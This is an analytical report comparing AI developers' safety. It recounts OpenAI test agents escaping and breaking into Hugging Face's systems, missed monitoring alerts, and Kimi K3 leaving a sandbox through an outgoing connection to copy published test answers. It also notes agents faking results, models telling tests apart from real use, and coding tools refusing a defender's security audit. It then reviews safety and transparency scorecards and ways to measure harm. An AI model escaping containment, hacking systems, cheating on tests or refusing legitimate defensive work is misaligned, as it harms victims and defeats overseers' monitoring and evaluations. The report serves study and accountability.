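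In Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the attack quickly and says the closed models were slower and more expensive. Hugging Face's written accounts describe GLM-5.2 as a tool for analysing the attack, so there is better evidence that it helped the investigation than that it helped stop the agents.

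The providers have a good reason for such refusals. OpenAI's filters are meant to stop its models from carrying out high-risk hacking tasks, and a filter that accepted anyone who claimed to be a defender would also accept attackers who lied. Anthropic's Fable 5 shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*, so without filters Fable 5 would give the public much the same hacking abilities as Mythos 5.

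Providers can instead check defenders in advance and relax the filters for them. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Joining earlier might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send another company a file full of its own passwords. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and did not ask providers to drop their filters.

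The filters hindered only the defender, because OpenAI had turned off the equivalent filters on the attacking models. The letter *Open models, open harnesses, open security* describes a similar case, in which a team asked Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to check the security of its own open-source project. One tool stopped early and the other proposed switching to a weaker model. But a model that will examine attack code for a defender is likely to do the same for an attacker.

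### Comparing the two responses

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About two and a half days after the agents got in | 11 days after the agents regained internet access, and six days after Hugging Face had cut them off |
| First disclosure | Three days after cutting off the agents | One day after linking its models to the attack |
| Full account | 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended | 26 August, more than five weeks after making the link |
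| Outside review | Forensic specialists; no independent report by 27 July | CrowdStrike checked the main findings; researchers from METR and Redwood Research published their own report |
| Main repairs | Closed the entry routes, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, improved alerts | Stopped the tests, rebuilt systems, locked away the research model, extended monitoring |

Hugging Face was quicker to detect the agents, but it had made their work easier. Several of its security tools gave warnings during the attack, but noze reports that nothing combined them. One misconfigured account gave the agents administrator access to several groups of machines at once. In an extract that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company admits a capable human attacker could have used the same weaknesses. It has since arranged for serious alerts to reach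 staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the agents much earlier. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a program reads the reasoning that a model writes as it works and looks for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI used it on most of its internal coding work but not on these tests, and cost was not the reason. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. According to Reuters' sources, the size of OpenAI's operation also made detection harder, because testing several advanced models at once produced so much data that one misbehaving agent was difficult to spot.

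OpenAI admitted responsibility promptly but was slow to give details. On 24 July Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. When Hugging Face published its full timeline, which came to 23 pages in print, OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its earlier statement, though these named the software through which the agents had escaped, which Hugging Face's account had not. In August OpenAI published a much more candid technical report. It revealed the missed warnings of May, June and July, which no outsider could have discovered from Hugging Face's logs.

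### How independent the outside review was

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to give them fuller data after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts too long for people to read themselves.

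OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier trouble in training, the company's handling of the incident and its repairs. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although the reviewers say the text notes any omission important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers influenced some of their decisions about the text. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy on the forum LessWrong, objected that a report edited on these terms shouldn't count as independent.

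That is too harsh, because the reviewers saw the agents' original reasoning and corrected the first explanation of what the agents were looking for. But their report can't establish whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June, or whether its repairs work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to have broader access in future, including to training data and the models themselves. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, checked OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI had hired it as an adviser. Hugging Face also brought in outside specialists, but noze points out that the company's timeline was still the victim's own account, with no independent confirmation.

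### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI did much more than fix the flaws that the agents had used. By 23 July it had stopped working with the research model's family and locked away the weights. It later paused part of the training of its newest models, and at the end of August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. According to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, OpenAI also reported flaws to JFrog, the maker of the software service, and JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight.

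A new rule addresses the decision of 27 June. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI published the rule, so outsiders can publicly hold the company to it, but they can't tell whether staff follow it because they can't see the alerts. Even perfect compliance might not be enough, since Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

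Schneier, a security expert, asked why the United States wasn't prosecuting OpenAI under its computer-crime law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet. One of his readers replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, because OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. If that reader is right, a law against deliberate hacking gives the public little power over a developer whose agents break into computers without being told to.

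### Kimi K3 looks up the answers

In August 2026 the American security firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also left a test environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) called this environment a British government sandbox, but according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, Frontier Security ran the test itself, using test software from UK AISI. The sandbox was meant to cut the model off from the internet, but it blocked only incoming connections. Kimi K3 used an outgoing connection to reach the code-sharing site GitHub and copied the published solutions.

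Kimi K3 didn't need a new software flaw to get out, and it didn't break into anyone's systems. It had no need to break in, because the answers were on a public website. The test therefore doesn't show what it would have done if the answers had been behind a password, or that it is more restrained than OpenAI's models. Both cases involve the same habit of cheating on a test when a shortcut is available.

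The models' safeguards also differed. OpenAI had deliberately weakened those on its models, whereas Kimi K3 was the version anyone could download, as Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* notes. Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, said publicly available models lack the internal guardrails that the leading companies build into theirs. Publishing a model doesn't cause this lack, because a developer can train the model not to cheat before releasing it, but Moonshot evidently hadn't trained Kimi K3 well enough in this respect.

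An outside firm could find this fault and publish it without Moonshot's agreement. Outsiders saw the evidence about OpenAI's research model only after an attack had become public and OpenAI had given them access. But OpenAI could restrict access to that model within days, whereas Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3.

### What the two cases can show

Neither case compares a small developer with a large one. Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack and hadn't trained the models involved. Its quick detection is evidence about its security team but doesn't show how well it would contain a dangerous model of its own. Moonshot also didn't run the test that Kimi K3 escaped.

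The July attack is strong evidence that money doesn't guarantee containment. OpenAI had specialist staff, working monitors and several weeks of warnings, and it still let the tests continue. This doesn't show that a poorer developer would have done better. One with weaker models wouldn't have faced this problem, but one with equally capable models might have had nobody on call to receive the alert that OpenAI missed. METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents escaped tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions, but the count depends on who looks for incidents and who reports them.

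The attack is one well-documented case of a defender using an open model for work that closed models had refused. It doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Publishing weights probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, which began during OpenAI's internal tests. An outside body might have prevented it if that body had received the alerts and had the power to enforce a published rule for stopping tests, but on 27 June OpenAI's own staff decided to let the run continue.

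## What the existing scorecards show

An incident such as the one at Hugging Face tests one or two companies on one occasion. Scorecards allow a broader comparison, because their authors ask the same questions about every company. Two of them seem to disagree about open developers. In the *AI Safety Index* that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, the four companies best known for open-weight models all finished in the bottom five of nine. But Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found that the open-weight developers were on average more transparent than the closed ones. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people build other products on.)

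The Safety Index comes out twice a year, and its latest edition is the fourth, from July. The most recent edition on the Transparency Index's website is the third, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from December 2025.

### How each team scores a company

The institute's staff collected evidence on the nine companies until 3 June 2026. They used company documents, news reports, the results of published safety tests and a 35-question survey. They sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

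The reviewers graded each domain as a whole and could weight its indicators as they liked. Since the domains count equally, the four indicators on existential safety (whether a company has a plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) together matter as much as the ten on sharing information. The institute doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed.

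Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded in December 2025, only Meta improved. The other seven scored lower than before, and DeepSeek fell furthest, from 1.02 to 0.47. The reviewers criticised the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause.

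The Transparency Index is closer to a checklist. Researchers from Stanford and three other universities asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company enforces its rules. A company gets a point for each answer it publishes in enough detail.

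Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. Companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The team wrote the other six, including Anthropic's, partly with a search tool built on Anthropic's Claude. The index covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so its evidence is about a year older than the institute's.

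Both indexes cover outside testing before release, rewards for people who report flaws, protection for whistleblowers, and system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Only the Transparency Index covers the size of the training data, the energy used in training and the cost of the model, while only the Safety Index grades the quality of a company's safety plans and its models' performance on safety tests. A company that published an alarming test result in full could therefore gain a point on the Transparency Index and lose marks on the Safety Index.

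### The eight companies in both

| Company | Safety Index | Transparency Index | Model scored for transparency | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | Claude 4, closed | US |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | o3, closed | US |
| Google | 2.01 | 41 | Gemini 2.5, closed | US |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | Llama 4, open-weight | US |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 | Qwen 3, open-weight | China |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | Grok 3, closed | US |
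| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 | R1, open-weight | China |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 | Medium 3, closed | France |

The scorecards mostly agree about these eight companies. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. The squared differences add up to 18, and half of that comes from DeepSeek, which is seventh for safety and fourth for transparency. The correlation is therefore 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79.

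The apparent disagreement comes from companies that only Wan and colleagues scored. Among the eight companies in the table, the three with open-weight models average 29.7 for transparency and the five with closed models average 30.8. Open developers lead in the full index because of IBM, which scored 95, and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs, which scored 66. The institute graded neither because it concentrates on companies with the most capable models, so nobody knows whether the most transparent companies would also get good safety grades.

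The scorecards agree partly because both teams rely mainly on what companies publish, so a company that does careful safety work but doesn't publish it looks careless in both. The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the first five places, with an average of 1.83, and the four that didn't (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the last four, with an average of 0.58. The answers gave the reviewers more evidence to credit, but companies with good safety practices may also be more willing to answer.

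The Transparency Index shows a similar pattern, with some evidence for both explanations. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the rest, partly because they disclosed things outsiders could not have found. But they also scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six questions where the evidence would have been public anyway, such as whether the company had released its weights.

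### What transparency goes with

The 13 transparency scores can be averaged in several ways. The small developers in the table are AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney (an image-generator company) and Writer (a startup that sells AI tools to businesses).

| How the companies are divided | Average score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Type of customer | Businesses only (4): 68.0 | Consumers or both (9): 28.6 |
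| Openness | Open-weight (5): 50.0 | Closed (8): 34.9 |
| Country | US (9): 43.0 | Elsewhere (4): 35.5 |
| Size | Small (5): 40.4 | Large (8): 40.9 |

Size makes almost no difference to the scores. Wan and colleagues report an average of 46.4 for established technology companies and 35.6 for startups. But the scores they list average 41.0 and 40.4, and the 46.4 figure is correct only without xAI, which scored 14. Their startups also include OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not small.

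The advantage of American companies also depends heavily on IBM. Without it, their average falls to 36.5, one point above the companies from elsewhere.

Openness matters more, though less than the averages suggest. The median open developer scored 32 and the median closed one 37, so the typical open developer was slightly less transparent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that a company with open weights is open about anything else. Meta, for example, published the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report.

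The open developers did have higher averages in all three main groups of questions, but their lead came mostly from questions about how they built their models. On several topics closer to safety, the closed developers did better:

| Topic | Open-weight: average share of points | Closed: average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 80% | 13% |
| How the company got its data | 52% | 18% |
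| Computing power | 40% | 17% |
| Risks and how the company tested for them | 40% | 28% |
| Safeguards added to the model | 32% | 40% |
| Monitoring and incident reports after release | 40% | 45% |
| Protections for products that use the model | 64% | 83% |

Open developers usually reveal more about what is inside their models, but closed developers may reveal more about how they handle misuse, perhaps because a company that runs its own service has more to report.

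The type of customer makes the largest difference to the scores. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to other businesses, took the first three places. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it asks what went into the model and how it was tested. Members of the public choosing a chatbot rarely ask. Amazon, also in the business group, scored only 39, so selling to businesses doesn't guarantee transparency. But if the explanation is right, businesses with money to spend have got more information out of developers than the general public has.

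IBM also shows how much a willing company can disclose. It was the only one of the 13 to publish code for training and running its model, enough detail about its training data for others to reproduce the data, and a test of the model's risks that outsiders could repeat. IBM is a large company, but it put the total cost of one model in this family at $10 million. Writer, in second place with 72, put the cost of its own model at $7 million to $8 million. Developers disclosed least about the models that probably took the most computing. The best transparency scores therefore come from cheap models, whose developers may have fewer secrets worth protecting. It isn't clear that a company would disclose as much about a frontier model.

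The effect of openness is harder to judge in the Safety Index. The four companies best known for open weights, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, average 0.64, while the five American companies average 1.78. But those four are also the only companies based outside the United States, and nine companies are too few to separate the effect of openness from that of nationality or of answering the survey.

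Money seems to help but doesn't guarantee a high score. The top four companies are all very rich, but Alibaba and xAI are also rich and scored below 1. Z.ai has far less money than Alibaba and tied with it.

Transparency can also fall quickly. The average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although the team had changed most of the questions and made some stricter. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. Some of the decline was real, because OpenAI named its computing supplier in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data.

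### Mistral's objection

Mistral argues that the Safety Index penalises open-weight developers. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company told the news agency AFP that the institute had designed the index for closed models, and that Mistral complies with the EU's AI Act. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said that businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can build in the safety controls they need. It also said that there is a risk in a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

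Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that Mistral had ignored the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

One can test the objection by asking which of the 37 indicators an open-weight developer could satisfy. A rough sorting looks like this:

| What an open-weight developer could do | Indicators | Examples |
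|---|---|---|
| Could not fully satisfy | 1 | Stopping users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning |
| Could satisfy only for copies it runs itself | 4 | Marking AI-made content; reporting incidents; monitoring the model throughout its life |
| Could satisfy cheaply, mainly with documents, signatures or answers | 14 | Most of a safety framework; a whistleblowing policy; published system prompts; the survey |
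| Could satisfy with about the same work as a closed developer | 18 | Tests for dangerous abilities; outside testing before release; good results on safety tests |

Mistral has a point about the five indicators in the first two rows. But the handicap they describe is real, and a safety grade that ignored it would be misleading.

These indicators also can't explain Mistral's rank. Three of the five, including the one on fine-tuning, belong to the Current Harms domain. Z.ai and Alibaba also publish open weights, and each got a C- in that domain, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while Mistral got an F. Even if Mistral had scored zero in this domain and the institute dropped it, Mistral's average over the other five domains would be only about 0.40, which is still a failing grade.

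Improving the cheap indicators would make more difference. Publishing a safety framework costs much less than training a model, though following the framework costs more than publishing it. Safety frameworks, governance and information sharing are the domains that depend most on documents and policies. If Mistral matched Meta's grades in these domains (C-, D+ and D+, worth 1.7, 1.3 and 1.3 points), its overall score would rise to between 0.7 and 0.9, close to those of Z.ai and Alibaba, without any change to its models.

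Mistral's argument about its customers is weaker than it looks. A hospital or bank that wants to build its own controls needs to know which dangers the developer tested for and what it found, but Wan and colleagues gave Mistral no points for its disclosures about risks. Openness doesn't explain that score, because the model they assessed, Medium 3, was closed. Mistral's total fell from 55 to 18 in a year, and it received none of the 34 points for information about how it built the model.

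Neither team has scored Large 4, whose weights Mistral published in October 2026. It would count as open-weight and should earn some points that Medium 3 didn't, but it also makes the lack of a safety framework matter more. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Mistral promotes the model as one of the five best on an index of hacking skills. Large 4 did very well on one of the index's three tests and much less well on the other two. Still, a company that advertises such skills should be able to explain what result would have stopped it from publishing the weights.

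The dispute is partly about whether the dangers are real. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American debate over AI safety a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down. The institute criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks from the most advanced models. A company that thinks people exaggerate existential risk will probably score badly in a domain devoted to it, whether its models are open or closed.

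The objection is more convincing about what the Safety Index omits. None of its 37 indicators gives a company credit specifically for publishing training data or code. Open weights might help on one indicator, support for outside safety research, which mentions access to models. If outside inspection makes models safer, as supporters of openness believe, the index undervalues it.

Two of the indicators measure a company's dealings with the institute's own campaign on AI risk: whether it answered the survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the institute had organised. A careful company could reasonably refuse to sign such a statement. But these are only two of the ten indicators in that domain, so they can't have changed any company's score much.

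The Transparency Index's researchers have interests too, which they declare. One co-founded Together AI, which runs open models for customers, and another joined Google after the team had finalized the scores.

### Harm and the developers nobody scores

Neither scorecard measures how much harm a developer causes. The institute's Current Harms domain comes closest, with results from safety tests and a record of serious incidents, but the institute concedes that this probably understates the harm. The domain also doesn't adjust for reach, so a company with a billion users will appear in more lawsuits and news reports than one with a million, even if its model is safer for each user. Journalists are also unlikely to trace a crime to a private copy of an open-weight model.

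The institute must also take official reports on trust. It could not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose how much they spend on it. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index described their measures against theft, but a description can't show whether the measures work. Direct tests of the models avoid some of these problems. In December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan published tests in which open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

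A low safety grade also means different things for different developers. The reviewers apply the same standards to every company, so a company that hasn't tested for dangerous abilities fails that domain whether its model is at the frontier or far behind it, even though such tests matter much less for a weak model.

This would be a serious problem if anyone used the index to grade small public or non-profit developers. But neither scorecard covers EleutherAI, Ai2 or the team behind Apertus, the developers closest to those in the claim. The institute chooses companies mainly for the capability of their models. Wan and colleagues leave out non-profit and academic developers because their practices naturally differ from those of for-profit companies.

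The nearest precedent is BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. It scored 85 on the 2024 Transparency Index, the highest score that year. Because two companies backed BigCode, its score is better evidence of what an open project can achieve than of what a poorly funded one can.

Other ratings partly fill the gap. Zingg and colleagues include Pythia, OLMo and Apertus in their classification but don't grade safety, and Casper and colleagues include only one university group in their count of reported safeguards.

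Apertus would probably do well on the Transparency Index's questions about data and code. Its safety grade is much harder to guess. The institute's reviewers would credit its outside tests before release and its published charter. But a university project may have no research programme on existential safety and no whistleblowing policy written for AI, and it would lose marks for lacking them even if its model were too weak to be dangerous.

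## How the claim could be tested

Scorecards mostly grade what developers publish, so a test of the claim would have to measure harm. It would need to compare developers whose models are equally capable, to see whether transparency reduces harm enough to make up for having fewer resources. Nobody seems to have run the full test, but researchers have tried several parts of it.

### Which developers to compare

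Suppose that having little money triples a developer's rate of serious failures and that transparency halves it. If the two effects simply multiply, a small, transparent developer compares with a large, secretive one like this:

relative failure rate = effect of fewer resources × effect of transparency = 3 × ½ = 1.5

The small developer would have 1.5 times as many failures as the large one, and the claim would be wrong as a general rule. If transparency removed three-quarters of the small developer's failures, it would have 0.75 times as many as the large one, and the claim would be right.

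To estimate the effects of size and transparency separately, researchers need to compare small and large developers, including transparent and secretive ones of each size. The two effects may also depend on each other, because a richer developer can afford to act on more of the faults that outsiders report.

Researchers would have to decide how to measure size and transparency before seeing any results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Z.ai's 2025 revenue as $105 million and its July 2026 market value as $65 billion, so whether the company counts as small depends on the measure. The questions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index are a reasonable start for measuring transparency. Researchers would also need to measure public control separately. Comparing Ai2 with the publicly run Apertus team, which is about as open, would give some idea of what public control adds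 to safety.

Matching models on capability is hard because the closest match depends on the task. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it. In hacking, GLM-5.2's closest match was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. A study of cyberattacks would therefore need to compare GLM-5.2 with a different model than a study of everyday mistakes would.

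Matching open and closed models by release date alone would be unfair to most open models. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, so a leading closed model from the same month would be more capable. But a closed model of equal capability is usually older, so its developer had less safety research to draw on. Researchers could compare each open model with two closed models, one of the same capability and one of the same age, and trust a result more if it held in both comparisons.

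### What to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures per million uses | Count incidents from several independent sources and divide by use | Nobody counts the use of private copies |
| Time to detection | From the first failure until somebody notices | Faults that nobody has noticed have no detection time |
| Time to repair | From the first report until a fix works | A quick fix may not last |
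| Share of copies repaired | Check versions at hosting companies and survey people who run their own copies | Downloads are a poor guide to copies in use |
| Share of safety claims that survive retesting | Outsiders repeat the developer's tests | A developer that claims nothing can't be wrong |

Researchers would have to divide each model's failures by how much it is used, so that a popular model doesn't look dangerous merely because many people use it. They would also have to define a serious failure in advance, for example as an injury, a large financial loss or a break-in, and report each kind separately.

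Researchers could measure how quickly developers repair faults by reporting the same new fault to every developer on the same day. Tricks that make one model answer questions it should refuse often work on others, so a suitable fault shouldn't be hard to find.

The share of copies repaired is easy to measure for a closed model and very hard for an open one. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm. Outsiders noticed, and OpenAI restored an earlier version for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month and could not be recalled by OpenAI. To find out how many copies had received a fix, a researcher would have to ask the hosting companies about theirs and guess about the rest.

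Retesting has already caught one exaggerated claim, though it was about ability rather than safety. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's own private software-engineering test, the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI could not check Z.ai's safety claims in the same way, because Z.ai had published no results for safeguards or for resistance to hijacking. If researchers counted only failed claims, a developer that published nothing would have a perfect record. They should therefore ask every developer the same questions and record which ones go unanswered.

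Outsiders cannot retest some claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside institutes ran their own evaluations, but Anthropic blacked out important sections and relied heavily on internal methods that outsiders could not repeat. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labels that would at least show who reported a result and whether anyone else can rerun the test.

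### How reporting bias can reverse a ranking

A transparent developer that had 10 serious incidents in a year and disclosed 90 per cent of them would report nine. A secretive developer that had 30 and disclosed 20 per cent would report six, and would look safer despite having had three times as many incidents.

In practice, disclosure can be rare. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the American securities regulator. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent, in those filings.

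Researchers can estimate the missing incidents if they have a second, independent source. Suppose that journalists and security researchers find 10 of the secretive developer's incidents, and that the developer had disclosed two of those 10. It then seems to disclose about a fifth of its incidents, so the six it disclosed point to a total of about 30. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals that they can't see all at once:

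estimated total = (disclosed × found by outsiders) ÷ found in both

| Invented developer | True incidents | Disclosed | Found by outsiders | Found in both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Secretive | 30 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 30 |

The estimates restore the correct order of the two developers, but when the numbers are this small, they can change a lot with one shared incident more or less. With one shared incident instead of two, the secretive developer's estimate would be 60, and with three it would be 20.

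The method also assumes that the sources are independent. If journalists learn of most incidents from the developer's own announcements, the two lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) gives the same warning about a more elaborate version of the method, which suggested that existing records covered 53 to 72 per cent of fatal incidents. Some AI incidents may also appear on no list, such as a crime that somebody plans with a private copy of a model.

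When there is no second source, researchers can still calculate how much hidden harm it would take to change the result. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends this approach for incident databases. In the invented example, the transparent developer had 10 incidents in total. The secretive developer has six public incidents, so it also had 10 in total if it disclosed 60 per cent of them. If it disclosed a smaller share, it had more than 10 and was the more dangerous of the two.

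### What incident databases can support

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects reports of harms and near misses involving AI. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. These figures are good evidence that AI caused or nearly caused harm many times, but they don't show whether AI became more dangerous per use or which developers are safest.

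The number of incidents recorded depends heavily on who is counting. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded an average of more than 300 incidents a month around the start of 2026, almost as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The OECD's monitor groups news reports automatically, whereas editors choose what goes into the AI Incident Database.

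Those editors' interests affect the totals. Many of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concerned Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed some fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local news (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or at a company. He also told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media interest in AI. As AI becomes routine, underreporting may instead bias the totals downwards, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that this growing effect is probably already the larger one.

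The database has two faults that favour small developers in a comparison with large ones. First, Allmendinger and colleagues note that databases built on news coverage give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. Second, 27 of the 148 new entries were scams, many of which involved a "purported" deepfake with no named model. If criminals made some of those deepfakes with altered open models, the database includes the harm but does not attribute it to the models' developers.

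Incident counts also need a denominator, such as the amount of use. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often that use does harm. They separated these three factors for American users who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm.

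| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated harm by two-thirds, but each conversation became less likely to cause harm. The estimates are rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues put only 59 per cent weight on the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not reach a conclusion, because attackers don't report how many attempts they make.

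The proposed test can still use the database to set a minimum for the true number of incidents, to help choose which failures to look for, and to supply one of the lists for a capture-recapture estimate.

### What a clean record can prove

A small developer may be able to say that nobody has reported a serious failure of its model. How much that proves depends on how many times people have used it. If a model fails in a share p of its uses, the chance of n independent uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

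(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A million uses without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 per million. At that rate, a model used a billion times a year would fail about 3,000 times a year.

A developer with known failures can have better evidence of safety than one with none. Suppose a large developer's model fails 100 times in a billion uses, or 0.1 times per million. If a small developer's model has no failures in a million uses, its failure rate is probably below 3 per million, a limit thirty times the large developer's rate. The small developer's model may be safer, but a million uses are too few to show it.

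The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If people notice and report only a tenth of them, the bound rises to 30 per million. The uses must also be relevant, because a million requests for recipes are no evidence of how a model answers a request for a pathogen. If one use in 100,000 is an attempt at misuse, a million uses contain about ten attempts. If all ten fail, that rules out only success rates above about 26 per cent.

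A record of safe use can't practically rule out rare disasters, so researchers have to rely on other evidence. For a disaster that happens once in 10 billion uses, a developer would need 30 billion uses without one, and by then the disaster might well have happened.

Capability tests check whether the model can perform a dangerous task at all, including after someone has altered it. Safeguard tests measure how often people succeed when they try hard to misuse the model, and can include thousands of relevant attempts in a few days. A safety case combines such results into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required offshore oil platform operators to write safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

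In a safety case for an open-weight model, the developer might argue that even an altered copy couldn't help a novice make a known pathogen. The developer would have to show that it had removed the relevant training data, that specialists had tried to teach the model the missing knowledge, and that the retrained model was no more useful for this purpose than models already available. Outsiders with the weights could test each step. A closed developer's case would depend more on monitoring and account bans, which outsiders can rarely check. If transparency does make developers safer against rare disasters, it probably does so partly by letting outsiders find bad arguments before anyone relies on them.

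These kinds of evidence share a weakness. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release. A safety case built on those tests could miss the same abilities.

### The same tests on matched models

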